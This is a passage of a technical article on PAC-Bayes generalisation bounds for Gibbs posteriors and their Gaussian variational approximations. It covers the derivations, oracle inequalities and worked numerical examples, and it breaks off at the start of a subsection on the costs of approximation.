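# PAC-Bayes risk bounds for Gibbs posteriors and their variational approximations

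## Risk, priors and Gibbs posteriors

PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of statistical learning theory that gives upper bounds on a learned predictor's error on new data. The predictor is typically drawn at random from a probability distribution. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the error stays below the bound with high probability over the training data. "Bayes" refers to two distributions, a prior that the learner fixes before seeing the data and a posterior that may depend on them. The Gibbs posterior, which is especially important in the theory, weights each predictor by its prior probability times a factor that decreases exponentially with its training error. Sampling from it can be slow when there are many data or many parameters, so practitioners often replace it with a variational approximation, the closest member of a simpler family such as the Gaussian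 distributions.

### The learning problem

The data are n examples (X_1, Y_1), …, (X_n, Y_n), drawn independently from an unknown distribution P. Each consists of an object X, such as a photograph, and a label Y. Each parameter θ in a set Θ defines a predictor f_θ; θ may hold the d coefficients of a linear rule or all the weights of a neural network. A loss function ℓ measures the error of each prediction. In classification this is usually the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and in regression it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The simplest bounds assume a loss between 0 and some constant C.

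The risk R(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y)] is the expected loss on a new example, and the empirical risk r_n(θ) is the average loss on the n training examples. We want a small R but can compute only r_n. Let R̄ be the smallest risk attained in the set of predictors. The excess risk of θ is then R(θ) − R̄.

The empirical risk r_n(θ) is a good estimate of the risk R(θ) when θ is chosen before seeing the data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the deviations of averages, to show that R(θ) exceeds r_n(θ) by more than C√(log(1/ε)/(2n)) with probability at most ε. But learners use the data to choose θ. The predictor with the lowest training error achieves it partly by chance, so a guarantee for one fixed θ does not cover that choice. If the set contains M predictors, a guarantee for all of them at once has log(M/ε) in place of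 log(1/ε). This bound is infinite for an infinite set, so PAC-Bayes theory replaces log M with a quantity that can stay finite.

### Priors and the Gibbs posterior

PAC-Bayes bounds include a divergence of the posterior ρ from a prior π. The prior is a probability distribution on Θ that does not depend on the data. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, points out that it need not reflect prior beliefs, despite its name. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, stresses that the guarantee holds whether or not the prior is true in any sense. A badly chosen prior weakens the bound but does not make it false. The posterior can be any distribution on Θ, and the learner may choose it after looking at the data. It need not be derived from the prior by Bayes' rule, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also notes.

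The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far ρ has moved from π:

K(ρ, π) = ∫ log(dρ/dπ) dρ.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if ρ puts mass where π puts none. On a finite set, a posterior that puts all its mass on a single θ has divergence log(1/π(θ)), which under a uniform prior is the log M from before. Under a continuous prior, every single point has probability zero, so a posterior concentrated on one point has infinite divergence. The theory uses random predictors because a posterior spread over a small region has finite divergence.

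The Gibbs posterior is

ρ̂_λ(dθ) = exp(−λ r_n(θ)) π(dθ) / ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ.

The number λ > 0 is called the inverse temperature, a term from thermodynamics, because r_n plays the role of energy (Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin, 2015, *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*). When λ is near 0 (high temperature), the Gibbs posterior is almost the prior. As λ grows, it concentrates on the parameters with the lowest training error. The Gibbs posterior minimises one of the standard PAC-Bayes bounds, so its formula is not arbitrary.

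For example, suppose three classifiers have equal prior weight and make 5, 6 and 15 mistakes on the same 50 training examples.

| | Training error | Weight under the prior | Weight at λ = 10 | Weight at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 | almost 0 |
| Average training error | | 0.173 | 0.122 | 0.102 |
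| KL divergence from the prior | | 0 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

With equal priors, the ratio of two weights is the exponential of λ times the difference in training error. The first two classifiers differ by 0.02, a single mistake, which changes the ratio by a factor of e^0.2, about 1.2, at λ = 10 and e^2, about 7.4, at λ = 100. Differences much smaller than 1/λ therefore hardly affect the weights. The last two rows of the table show how λ controls the trade-off between reducing training error and staying close to the prior. The prior can still matter at low temperature. If the second classifier had started with weight 0.8 and the others with 0.1 each, then at λ = 100 it would still have slightly more weight than the first, 0.52 against 0.48, despite its extra mistake.

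### Three kinds of risk

A learner who has settled on a posterior ρ can predict with it in several ways, and they do not have the same risk.

One way to predict with ρ is to draw a fresh θ from it for every new input and use f_θ. In classification this procedure is called the Gibbs classifier, and it may give the same input different labels on different draws. Its expected loss is the integrated risk ∫ R dρ, which most PAC-Bayes bounds control.

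Another option is to draw θ once and keep it. The risk R(θ) is then random. Suppose the three classifiers above have true risks 0.14, 0.13 and 0.30. At λ = 10 the integrated risk is about 0.147, yet roughly one draw in fourteen selects the classifier with risk 0.30. A bound on the average does not rule this out. Alquier proves a separate bound for the single draw, which holds with probability at least 1 − ε over the training data and the draw together. It replaces the KL divergence with the log density ratio log(dρ/dπ) at the drawn θ. The average of this ratio under ρ is the KL divergence, so the penalty is the same on average but can be smaller or larger for an individual draw. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) study such bounds, known as "disintegrated" bounds, in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*. They give medical diagnosis as a case where a single reproducible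 answer is needed.

The learner can also combine the predictors instead of sampling them. In regression this means the averaged predictor f_ρ(x) = ∫ f_θ(x) ρ(dθ). If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, Jensen's inequality gives, for every example (x, y),

ℓ(f_ρ(x), y) ≤ ∫ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ρ(dθ).

Taking the expectation of both sides over new examples gives R(f_ρ) ≤ ∫ R dρ, so any bound on the integrated risk also bounds the risk of the averaged predictor. For the squared loss, the gap between the two risks is the variance of the predictions f_θ(x) under ρ, averaged over inputs. If two equally weighted predictors give 1 and 3 and the truth is 5, their losses are 16 and 4, with mean 10. Their average prediction is 2, with loss 9, and the difference of 1 is the variance of the two predictions.

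The 0-1 loss is not convex, so this argument fails for classification, where the natural combination is a majority vote weighted by ρ. A weaker guarantee survives. For an example (x, y), let W(x, y) be the total posterior weight of the classifiers that get it wrong. The vote can err only if W is at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality,

P(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2 E[W] = 2 ∫ R dρ,

because the mean of W is the integrated risk. The majority vote thus errs at most twice as often as the Gibbs classifier. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, prove the same thing one example at a time, counting a tied vote as an error.

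Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) note in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that some situations reach the factor of two. If classifiers with 51% of the weight err on the same tenth of the inputs and there are no other errors, the integrated risk is 0.051 and the vote errs on 10% of inputs, so voting does harm. More often the bound is far too pessimistic. If classifiers with 49% of the weight err on each input, the vote is always correct, but the integrated risk is 0.49 and the bound on the vote's risk is 0.98. Germain and colleagues attribute this to the integrated risk reflecting only the average quality of the classifiers, not whether their mistakes coincide.

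McAllester expected voting to do better than random selection, but in 2003 proving a better guarantee was still an open problem. Later bounds, several of which Bastian and colleagues review, make progress by using more about W than its mean. The second-order bound is four times the probability that two classifiers drawn independently from ρ both err on the same example. The C-bound also takes account of how often two such classifiers disagree, and it applies when the integrated risk is at most 1/2. If three equally weighted binary classifiers each err on a different third of the inputs, the vote never errs, and the factor-two bound gives 0.67, the second-order bound 0.44 and the C-bound 0. In practice the learner must estimate these quantities from data, which increases all three bounds.

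### Certificates and rates

The learner can compute the right-hand side of an empirical bound from the training data, so the bound provides a certificate. Alquier gives the example of a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99 over the draw of the training set. In a more detailed example, Alquier takes 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, with a lowest empirical risk of 0.26. For a Gibbs posterior built on the uniform prior with a suitable λ, the integrated risk is then at most 0.322 with probability at least 0.95. The usual empirical bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the certificate is valid however the learner arrived at ρ. McAllester counts this as a practical advantage, because a learner that searches the predictors incompletely still gets a guarantee for whatever it finds.

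From the certificate alone, though, nobody can tell whether 0.12 would fall with a larger sample or whether it is the best that these predictors can do. An oracle inequality answers that question. In its simplest form it is

∫ R dρ̂_λ ≤ R̄ + a remainder that shrinks as n grows.

An oracle inequality is named for its comparison with the choice that an oracle who knew R would make. It gives a rate but no certificate, since R̄ is unknown. A remainder of order √(d/n) halves when the sample quadruples, and one of order d/n falls to a quarter. Alquier and colleagues prove both empirical bounds and oracle inequalities, for the Gibbs posterior and for its variational approximation, because their empirical bounds do not show how fast the risk converges. Empirical bounds also serve as steps in the proofs of oracle inequalities, and an oracle inequality is a good way to find out, before any computation,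 whether a method is likely to have small empirical bounds.

### When the Gibbs posterior is a Bayesian posterior

Ordinary Bayesian inference is a special case of the Gibbs posterior. Suppose each θ specifies a probability density p_θ for the data, and let the loss be the log loss, −log p_θ. The empirical risk is then −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(Z_i), where Z_i is the i-th observation. At λ = n, the factor exp(−λ r_n(θ)) is the product of the densities p_θ(Z_i), which is the likelihood. Multiplying it by the prior and normalising gives the Bayesian posterior. Germain and colleagues add that the normalising constant is then the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models. With the log loss and λ smaller than n, the result is a fractional or tempered posterior, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. Some other losses also correspond to a likelihood. For example, the squared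 loss corresponds to a regression model with Gaussian noise of variance n/(2λ).

The simplest bounds assume a loss between 0 and C, so they usually don't apply to Bayesian inference, despite the identity. The log loss is usually unbounded because a density can be arbitrarily close to zero at an observed point. The Gibbs posterior, however, does not require a probability model. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives this as the motivation for using a general loss, which remains well defined when the likelihood is misspecified.

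### Origins

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) gave the first result in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. Shawe-Taylor's lecture slides, *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, describe it as the first formal link between the marginal likelihood and generalisation. The bound depended on the dimension of the space and the volume of the largest sphere that fits among the parameters consistent with the training data. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, gave guarantees for an arbitrary prior, including a simple one for countable sets in which log(1/π(θ)) replaces log M. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, extended the approach to arbitrary posteriors on continuous parameter sets, with the KL divergence as the penalty. These were all empirical bounds. Olivier Catoni then proved the first oracle PAC-Bayes bounds, in work that led to a 2007 monograph.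 Gibbs posteriors remained hard to compute, while variational approximations were fast but had little theory behind them. In 2016 Alquier and colleagues published the journal version of their study, whose main finding is that the variational approximation often converges at the same rate as the Gibbs posterior it replaces.

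## How the bounds are derived

The empirical bounds and the oracle inequalities both come from one short argument. The argument has to allow for the dependence of ρ on the training data. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, quantifies the dependence with an inequality that holds for every λ > 0, every prior π and every posterior ρ:

∫ R dρ − ∫ r_n dρ ≤ (1/λ) log ∫ exp(λ[R − r_n]) dπ + K(ρ, π)/λ.

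The first term on the right is random but does not depend on ρ, so it is enough to control this one random number. The KL divergence accounts for the learner's freedom to choose ρ.

### The empirical bound

We assume the loss lies in [0, 1]. If it instead lies in [0, C], the term λ/(8n) below becomes λC²/(8n). We write E for the average over training sets.

We start with a single fixed θ. Hoeffding's inequality, in its exponential form, is

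E exp(λ[R(θ) − r_n(θ)]) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

The difference R(θ) − r_n(θ) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so the left side is a product of n factors, one for each example. The logarithm of one factor, as a function of t = λ/n, has value and slope zero at t = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of the loss under a reweighted distribution, which is at most 1/4 because the loss lies in an interval of length 1. The logarithm is therefore at most t²/8, and the n logarithms sum to at most n(λ/n)²/8 = λ²/(8n).

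The next step is to average over the prior. The right side is the same for every θ, so the inequality survives averaging under π. Because π does not depend on the data, Fubini's theorem allows us to exchange the two averages:

E ∫ exp(λ[R − r_n]) dπ ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

This exchange requires a prior that is fixed before the data are observed. If the prior depended on the sample, the weights on the parameters would vary with r_n, and the inequality for a fixed θ would no longer apply.

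To pass from the prior to an arbitrary posterior we need the Donsker-Varadhan formula. For any bounded function h on Θ,

log ∫ e^h dπ = sup over ρ of { ∫ h dρ − K(ρ, π) }.

Alquier credits Kullback with the finite case and Donsker and Varadhan with the general one. The proof takes a few lines. Let π_h be the distribution whose density with respect to π is e^h / ∫ e^h dπ. The logarithm of this density is h − log ∫ e^h dπ, so for any ρ with finite K(ρ, π),

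K(ρ, π_h) = K(ρ, π) − ∫ h dρ + log ∫ e^h dπ.

The left side is never negative, so ∫ h dρ − K(ρ, π) is at most log ∫ e^h dπ, with equality at ρ = π_h. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) points out that the shortfall at any other ρ is exactly K(ρ, π_h). The rest of this section uses this exact form three more times.

With h = λ(R − r_n), the formula turns the averaged inequality into

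E exp( sup over ρ of { λ ∫ (R − r_n) dρ − K(ρ, π) } − λ²/(8n) ) ≤ 1.

Markov's inequality finishes the proof. A non-negative random variable with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/ε with probability at most ε. So with probability at least 1 − ε the exponent is at most log(1/ε), and dividing by λ gives Catoni's empirical bound:

∫ R dρ ≤ ∫ r_n dρ + λ/(8n) + [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/λ, for all ρ at once.

The term λ/(8n) accounts for random fluctuations in the training error and grows with λ. The other term accounts for the choice of ρ and the confidence level, and shrinks as λ grows.

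The proof first uses the Donsker-Varadhan formula to relate every posterior to the same prior deterministically. It then applies Markov's inequality once, to a single random quantity. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains how this avoids a union bound, which would add up the failure probabilities of all the predictors.

*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) states explicitly that the learner fixes π, ε, n and λ before seeing the data and may choose any ρ afterwards. If the learner tries twenty values of λ and reports the smallest bound, the theorem doesn't apply to that bound unless they correct for the search.

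The same goes for the sample size. A learner who collects data until the bound looks good has let the data choose n. Chugg and colleagues remove this restriction by following the exponential from the Hoeffding step as the examples arrive. Write μ = λ/n and let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on example i. The quantity

exp( μ Σ_{i ≤ t} [R(θ) − ℓ_i(θ)] − tμ²/8 )

starts at 1, and its expected value after the next example is never above its present value. Probabilists call such a process a supermartingale. Its average over the prior is one too. Ville's inequality, an extension of Markov's, gives such a process a probability of at most ε of ever exceeding 1/ε. The result is a bound for all sample sizes t and all ρ at once:

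∫ R dρ ≤ ∫ r_t dρ + λ/(8n) + [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/(λt/n).

At t = n this is Catoni's bound again, so the stronger guarantee costs nothing there.

Catoni's monograph also gives a tighter version of the bound for the 0-1 loss. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, even when the error rate is far from one half. Catoni uses the exact exponential moment of a Bernoulli variable with mean R(θ). For 1,000 examples, an average training error of 0.2 and an average divergence of 10, the resulting bound on the expected risk is below 0.2604, compared with 0.271 for the Hoeffding version with its best λ. Other variants, such as the binary-KL bound, also start from a different exponential inequality and then follow the same steps.

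### Why the Gibbs posterior is the best choice

Only two terms of the empirical bound depend on ρ, namely ∫ r_n dρ and K(ρ, π)/λ. Taking h = −λ r_n in the identity behind the Donsker-Varadhan formula gives

∫ r_n dρ + K(ρ, π)/λ = −(1/λ) log ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ + K(ρ, ρ̂_λ)/λ.

The first term on the right is the same for all ρ, and the second is zero only at the Gibbs posterior. So for a fixed λ, the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimiser of the bound. Within a restricted family, the bound is minimised by the member with the smallest divergence K(ρ, ρ̂_λ), which is the variational approximation.

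The three classifiers from the previous section, with training errors 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30, illustrate the trade-off. At λ = 10, the left side is 0.143 for the Gibbs posterior, 0.173 for the uniform prior and 0.210 for a point mass on the best classifier. The point mass has the lowest training error of the three distributions but the worst bound, because its divergence from the prior is log 3, about 1.10, and dividing this by λ = 10 leaves a penalty of 0.11, which outweighs its lower training error.

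In statistical mechanics, quantities such as −(1/λ) log ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ are called free energies. The certificate for the Gibbs posterior is this free energy plus λ/(8n) + log(1/ε)/λ. Catoni observes that a single draw from the Gibbs posterior has the same certificate, with probability taken over both the training set and the draw. In the single-draw bound, the penalty at the drawn θ is (1/λ) log(dρ̂_λ/dπ)(θ), which for the Gibbs posterior equals −r_n(θ) plus the free energy. A draw with a higher training error therefore has a penalty lower by the same amount, so the sum of the two is the same for every draw.

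Averaging over training sets shows more clearly what the KL term measures. If we use Jensen's inequality in place of Markov's at the last step, we obtain a bound on the expected risk:

E ∫ R dρ ≤ E ∫ r_n dρ + λ/(8n) + E K(ρ, π)/λ.

Let ρ* be the average of the posterior ρ over all possible training sets. Catoni splits the last term with the identity

E K(ρ, π) = E K(ρ, ρ*) + K(ρ*, π).

E K(ρ, ρ*) is the mutual information between the training set and the drawn parameter, that is, how much one can learn about the data from the draw. It does not depend on the prior. The remainder, K(ρ*, π), measures how much the average posterior ρ* differs from the prior π. The ideal prior is ρ*, but no learner can use it because it depends on the unknown distribution P. Practical priors are more spread out, which makes their bounds looser.

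### A finite class

Take M = 1,000 predictors with a uniform prior, n = 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05. The Gibbs posterior does at least as well as a point mass on the predictor with the lowest training error, whose divergence from the prior is log M:

∫ R dρ̂_λ ≤ min r_n + λ/(8n) + log(M/ε)/λ.

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when they are equal, which happens at λ = √(8n log(M/ε)). Here log(M/ε) is about 9.9, so λ is about 890 and each term is about 0.011. The whole gap is √(log(M/ε)/(2n)), or about 0.022. With probability at least 0.95, the integrated risk of the Gibbs posterior is thus no more than 0.022 above the lowest training error. (Alquier's tutorial prints the formula for λ with the logarithm in the denominator. That is a slip: it would give a λ of about 90 and a gap of about 0.111.)

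A union bound gives the same 0.022 for the predictor with the lowest training error, as does Catoni's bound applied directly to the point mass on that predictor. Alquier notes that λ appears only in the proof for the point mass, so a poor choice loosens the bound without changing the predictor. With the Gibbs posterior, which depends on λ, a poor choice can also make the predictions worse.

Increasing the number of predictors from a thousand to a million only raises the gap at the best λ from 0.022 to 0.029. A non-uniform prior can have a larger effect, because log(1/π(θ)) then replaces log M. At λ = 890, the gap is about 0.015 for a predictor with prior weight 1/2 and 0.030 for one with prior weight one in a million. The best λ then depends on which predictor turns out to be good, which is not known in advance.

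The comparison with a single point mass also gives a looser bound than necessary when several predictors tie for the lowest training error. If 100 of the 1,000 predictors tie, a posterior spread evenly over them has a divergence of log 10 instead of log 1,000, and the gap at the same λ drops from 0.022 to 0.017. A union bound over the 1,000 predictors does not get tighter when predictors tie.

### The Hoeffding assumption

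Nothing in the proof after the Hoeffding step uses the fact that the loss is bounded. It needs only a bound on the exponential moment after averaging over the prior. Alquier and colleagues therefore make this their assumption. There must be a function f and an interval of values of λ on which

∫ E exp(λ[R − r_n]) dπ ≤ exp(f(λ, n)) and ∫ E exp(λ[r_n − R]) dπ ≤ exp(f(λ, n)).

They call it the Hoeffding assumption and admit that the name is not standard. Under it the empirical bound becomes

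∫ R dρ ≤ ∫ r_n dρ + [f(λ, n) + K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/λ.

Since the assumption concerns an average over the prior, it can hold for unbounded losses if the prior rarely produces extreme parameters. One example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩) for labels y of −1 or 1, which is unbounded in θ. For inputs of length at most c and a centred Gaussian prior with variance ϑ² in each coordinate, the exponential moment grows like exp(λ²c²‖θ‖²/(4n)). The Gaussian density decays fast enough to keep the average finite as long as λ²c²ϑ² < 2n. This condition limits λ, so a wider prior requires a higher temperature.

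For the 0-1 loss, Alquier and colleagues use f(λ, n) = λ²/(2n). The derivation above gives λ²/(8n), which has the sharp constant and is four times smaller. Their value is the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for a loss with range 2. The bounds remain valid and the rates do not change, but the remainder at the best λ is twice as large as necessary, which matters when the bound is used as a numerical certificate. In the finite example, their constant would halve the recommended λ to 445 and double the gap to 0.045.

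### The oracle inequality

To compare the Gibbs posterior with the smallest risk R̄, Alquier and colleagues use deviation bounds in both directions. They give each a failure probability of ε/2, so that with probability at least 1 − ε both of the following hold for every ρ:

λ ∫ R dρ ≤ λ ∫ r_n dρ + f(λ, n) + K(ρ, π) + log(2/ε),

λ ∫ r_n dρ ≤ λ ∫ R dρ + f(λ, n) + K(ρ, π) + log(2/ε).

The upper line is the empirical bound. The lower line is proved the same way with R and r_n exchanged, which is why the Hoeffding assumption covers both R − r_n and r_n − R.

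Now apply the upper line to the Gibbs posterior. Its right side contains λ ∫ r_n dρ̂_λ + K(ρ̂_λ, π), which the Gibbs posterior makes as small as possible. We may therefore replace ρ̂_λ there by any other distribution ρ, and the inequality still holds:

λ ∫ R dρ̂_λ ≤ λ ∫ r_n dρ + f(λ, n) + K(ρ, π) + log(2/ε).

The right side still contains the training error, but now it is that of ρ, and the lower line bounds it in terms of the risk of ρ. Substituting, dividing by λ and choosing the best ρ gives the oracle inequality for the Gibbs posterior:

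∫ R dρ̂_λ ≤ inf over ρ of { ∫ R dρ + (2/λ)[f(λ, n) + K(ρ, π) + log(2/ε)] }.

The factor of 2 in front of the bracket arises because the proof converts between risk and training error twice, once for ρ̂_λ and once for ρ, and each conversion adds f, a KL divergence and a logarithm. The 2 inside the logarithm comes from splitting ε between the two bounds. Minimising over a smaller family F instead of all distributions gives the corresponding inequality for the variational approximation.

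The doubled KL divergence is a convenience of the proof and not a property of the Gibbs posterior. The best ρ in the infimum depends on R and π but not on the data. For a fixed ρ of this kind and a loss in [0, 1], the ordinary Hoeffding inequality already gives

∫ r_n dρ ≤ ∫ R dρ + √(log(2/ε)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − ε/2, and no KL divergence appears. If we use this in place of the lower line, K(ρ, π) enters only once, at the price of an extra term of order 1/√n. On average over training sets there is not even that term, because E r_n = R for every fixed θ. Alquier obtains

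E ∫ R dρ̂_λ ≤ inf over ρ of { ∫ R dρ + λ/(8n) + K(ρ, π)/λ }.

The finite example shows how much these choices matter. Each row of the table uses the λ that minimises its own remainder.

| Guarantee for the Gibbs posterior | Compared with | λ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical bound, probability 0.95 | Lowest training error | 890 | 0.022 |
| Oracle inequality, probability 0.95, f = λ²/(8n) | R̄ | 921 | 0.046 |
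| The same with f = λ²/(2n) | R̄ | 460 | 0.092 |
| Oracle inequality with a fixed comparison ρ, probability 0.95 | R̄ | 921 | 0.037 |
| Oracle inequality on average over training sets | R̄ | 743 | 0.019 |

All five remainders shrink at the rate 1/√n, but their constants differ by a factor of almost five, so the remainder in an oracle inequality is not a forecast of the actual excess risk.

### From the infimum to the prior mass of good parameters

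The infimum over all distributions looks hard to evaluate, but the Donsker-Varadhan formula does it at once. With h = −λR/2,

inf over ρ of { ∫ R dρ + (2/λ) K(ρ, π) } = −(2/λ) log ∫ exp(−λR/2) dπ.

The oracle inequality then becomes

∫ R dρ̂_λ ≤ −(2/λ) log ∫ exp(−λR/2) dπ + (2/λ)[f(λ, n) + log(2/ε)].

The minimising ρ is the population Gibbs measure π_{λ/2}, which is proportional to exp(−λR/2) times the prior. It uses the true risk where the Gibbs posterior uses the training error, and its inverse temperature is half as large because the KL divergence is doubled.

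The integral on the right is large when the prior gives enough weight to parameters with low risk. To see this, keep only the parameters whose risk is within η of the best. On this set exp(−λR/2) is at least exp(−λ(R̄ + η)/2), and therefore

−(2/λ) log ∫ exp(−λR/2) dπ ≤ R̄ + η + (2/λ) log(1/π(R ≤ R̄ + η)).

The learner can allow the risk to be worse by a small amount η in exchange for a larger set of acceptable parameters. If a thousandth of the prior mass lies within η = 0.01 of the best risk, then at λ = 1,000 the excess over R̄ is at most 0.01 + 0.014 = 0.024. The number of parameters affects this bound only through the prior mass of the acceptable set, which was at least 1/M in the finite class.

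Catoni reads the same integral as an accumulation over temperatures. The derivative of −log ∫ exp(−βR) dπ with respect to β is the mean risk under the population Gibbs measure π_β, so

−log ∫ exp(−λR) dπ = ∫_0^λ (∫ R dπ_β) dβ.

This term is therefore small if the mean risk approaches R̄ quickly as the inverse temperature β grows. Catoni measures this speed with a dimension D, defined as the largest value of β(∫ R dπ_β − R̄) over all β. The mean excess risk under π_β is then at most D/β, and for a loss in [0, 1] it is also at most 1. Integrating the smaller of these two bounds from 0 to λ gives at most D log(eλ/D) when λ is at least D. Dividing by λ shows that the term exceeds R̄ by at most (D/λ) log(eλ/D).

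For a regular model with d parameters, a Laplace approximation gives the cost explicitly. "Regular" means here that the risk has a single minimiser θ̄, that near it

R(θ) ≈ R̄ + ½ (θ − θ̄)ᵀ H (θ − θ̄)

with an invertible matrix H of second derivatives, and that the prior has a positive, continuous density p at θ̄. For large β, only parameters near θ̄ contribute to the integral. There the prior density is almost constant and the rest is a Gaussian integral, so

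∫ exp(−β(R − R̄)) dπ ≈ p(θ̄) (2π/β)^(d/2) det(H)^(−1/2),

where the π on the right is the number 3.14. Taking logarithms,

−log ∫ exp(−β(R − R̄)) dπ ≈ (d/2) log β + a constant that depends on p(θ̄), H and d.

In the oracle inequality, β = λ/2 and the factor in front is 2/λ. The parameters' contribution to the bound is therefore (2/λ)(d/2) log(λ/2), which is (d/λ) log λ up to terms of order d/λ.

An excess risk of 1/β allows an error of order 1/√β in each coordinate. The region within that error has volume and prior mass of order β^(−d/2), so each of the d coordinates contributes ½ log β to the logarithm of the inverse prior mass.

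For a single parameter θ with a uniform prior on [−1, 1] and excess risk θ²/2, the Laplace formula gives 0.0058 at λ = 1,000, and the simpler prior-mass bound, with its best η of 0.001, gives 0.0072. At λ = 10,000, the Laplace value is 0.0008. A tenfold increase in λ thus reduces the Laplace value only about sevenfold, because the logarithm in the formula grows with λ.

The factor of one half depends on the risk having a smooth, bowl-shaped minimum. If we know only that the excess risk grows at most linearly with the distance from θ̄, the permitted error in each coordinate is of order 1/β. The guaranteed prior mass is then only of order β^(−d), and the bound on the complexity term doubles to (2d/λ) log λ. If some parameters are redundant, moving along a redundant direction does not change the risk, so H is not invertible and the complexity term can be well below (d/λ) log λ.

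*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* links the regular case to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a familiar rule for choosing between models. When β is proportional to n, the logarithm of the integral contains (d/2) log n, which is the BIC penalty. The paper concludes that picking the model with the best balance of fit and complexity amounts to picking the one with the tightest PAC-Bayes bound. This equivalence holds only for the leading terms. The constant includes −log p(θ̄), which can be large if the prior puts little density near the best parameter, and the approximation assumes that d is fixed while β grows.

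For a loss in [0, 1] with f = λ²/(8n), all the pieces together give

∫ R dρ̂_λ ≤ R̄ + λ/(4n) + (d/λ) log λ + terms of order 1/λ for fixed d and ε.

The best λ is about 2√(nd log λ), which makes the two main terms equal, and their sum is √(d log λ / n). For d = 10 and n = 10,000, λ is about 1,700 and the excess risk is at most about 0.086, before the smaller terms. The rate is as slow as √(d/n), up to logarithms, because of the fluctuation term λ/(4n), not the number of parameters itself. If λ were proportional to n, the parameters would contribute only about (d/n) log n, but λ/(4n) would no longer shrink as n grows. When the loss satisfies a further condition, a sharper inequality for the excess loss can remove this limitation.

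## What a variational approximation costs

The Gibbs posterior minimises the empirical bound, but its normalising constant ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ is an integral over all d parameters and rarely has a closed form. A variational approximation turns the problem into an optimisation. The learner picks a family F of distributions that are easy to work with, and uses the member closest to the Gibbs posterior:

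ρ̃_λ = argmin over ρ in F of K(ρ, ρ̂_λ).

Although the Gibbs posterior appears in this definition, the learner does not need its normalising constant. The previous section derived the identity

∫ r_n dρ + K(ρ, π)/λ = −(1/λ) log ∫ exp(−λ r_n) dπ + K(ρ, ρ̂_λ)/λ.

Minimising K(ρ, ρ̂_λ) over F is the same as minimising the left side, which contains only the training error and the divergence from the prior. Fitting ρ̃_λ therefore finds the member of F with the smallest certificate. With the log loss and λ = n, the left side times −n is the evidence lower bound, which Bayesian statisticians maximise when they fit a variational approximation.

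The order of the arguments in K(ρ, ρ̂_λ) matters because the divergence averages the log density ratio under ρ. It is large when ρ puts mass where the Gibbs posterior has almost none, but it is much less sensitive to regions that ρ leaves out. If the Gibbs posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, a ρ that matches one and ignores the other has a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.69.

### Gaussian families

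Alquier and colleagues study three nested families of Gaussian distributions on the parameters. A spherical Gaussian N(m, σ²I) has one variance for all coordinates, a diagonal Gaussian has a separate variance σ_i² for each coordinate but no correlations, and a full-covariance Gaussian N(m, Σ) allows any covariance matrix. With 1,000 parameters, the learner must fit 1,001 numbers for a spherical Gaussian, 2,000 for a diagonal one and 501,500 for a full-covariance one. The diagonal family is a mean-field family, in which separate blocks of parameters are independent. The blocks in a mean-field family need not be Gaussian.

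For the Gaussian prior N(0, ϑ²I), the divergence has a closed form:

K(N(m, Σ), π) = ½ [ ‖m‖²/ϑ² + tr(Σ)/ϑ² − d + d log ϑ² − log det Σ ].

For a diagonal Gaussian this becomes

K = ‖m‖²/(2ϑ²) + ½ Σ_i [ σ_i²/ϑ² − 1 − log(σ_i²/ϑ²) ].

The first term grows as the mean moves away from zero. Each bracket is zero when σ_i = ϑ and positive otherwise. Once σ_i is much smaller than ϑ, each halving of σ_i adds about 0.69 nats.

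As σ_i goes to zero the logarithm grows without limit, just as we would expect, since a point mass has infinite divergence from a continuous prior. A learner who wants a certificate for a single fitted θ therefore has to surround it with a Gaussian of positive width. The divergence grows slowly as that width shrinks. If ten coordinates each have a standard deviation of ϑ/1000, their variances contribute 64 nats in total, which adds 0.064 to the bound at λ = 1,000.

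### Two exact costs

The identity above also gives the cost of restricting the choice to F. The empirical bound is its left side plus terms that do not depend on ρ, so

(empirical bound for ρ̃_λ) − (empirical bound for ρ̂_λ) = K(ρ̃_λ, ρ̂_λ)/λ.

The learner can compute the bound for ρ̃_λ but usually not this difference, which again involves the normalising constant. The bound is still valid, but it is larger than the best possible one by an unknown amount.

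The second cost concerns the oracle inequality. Let B_λ(F) be its right side when the infimum runs over F:

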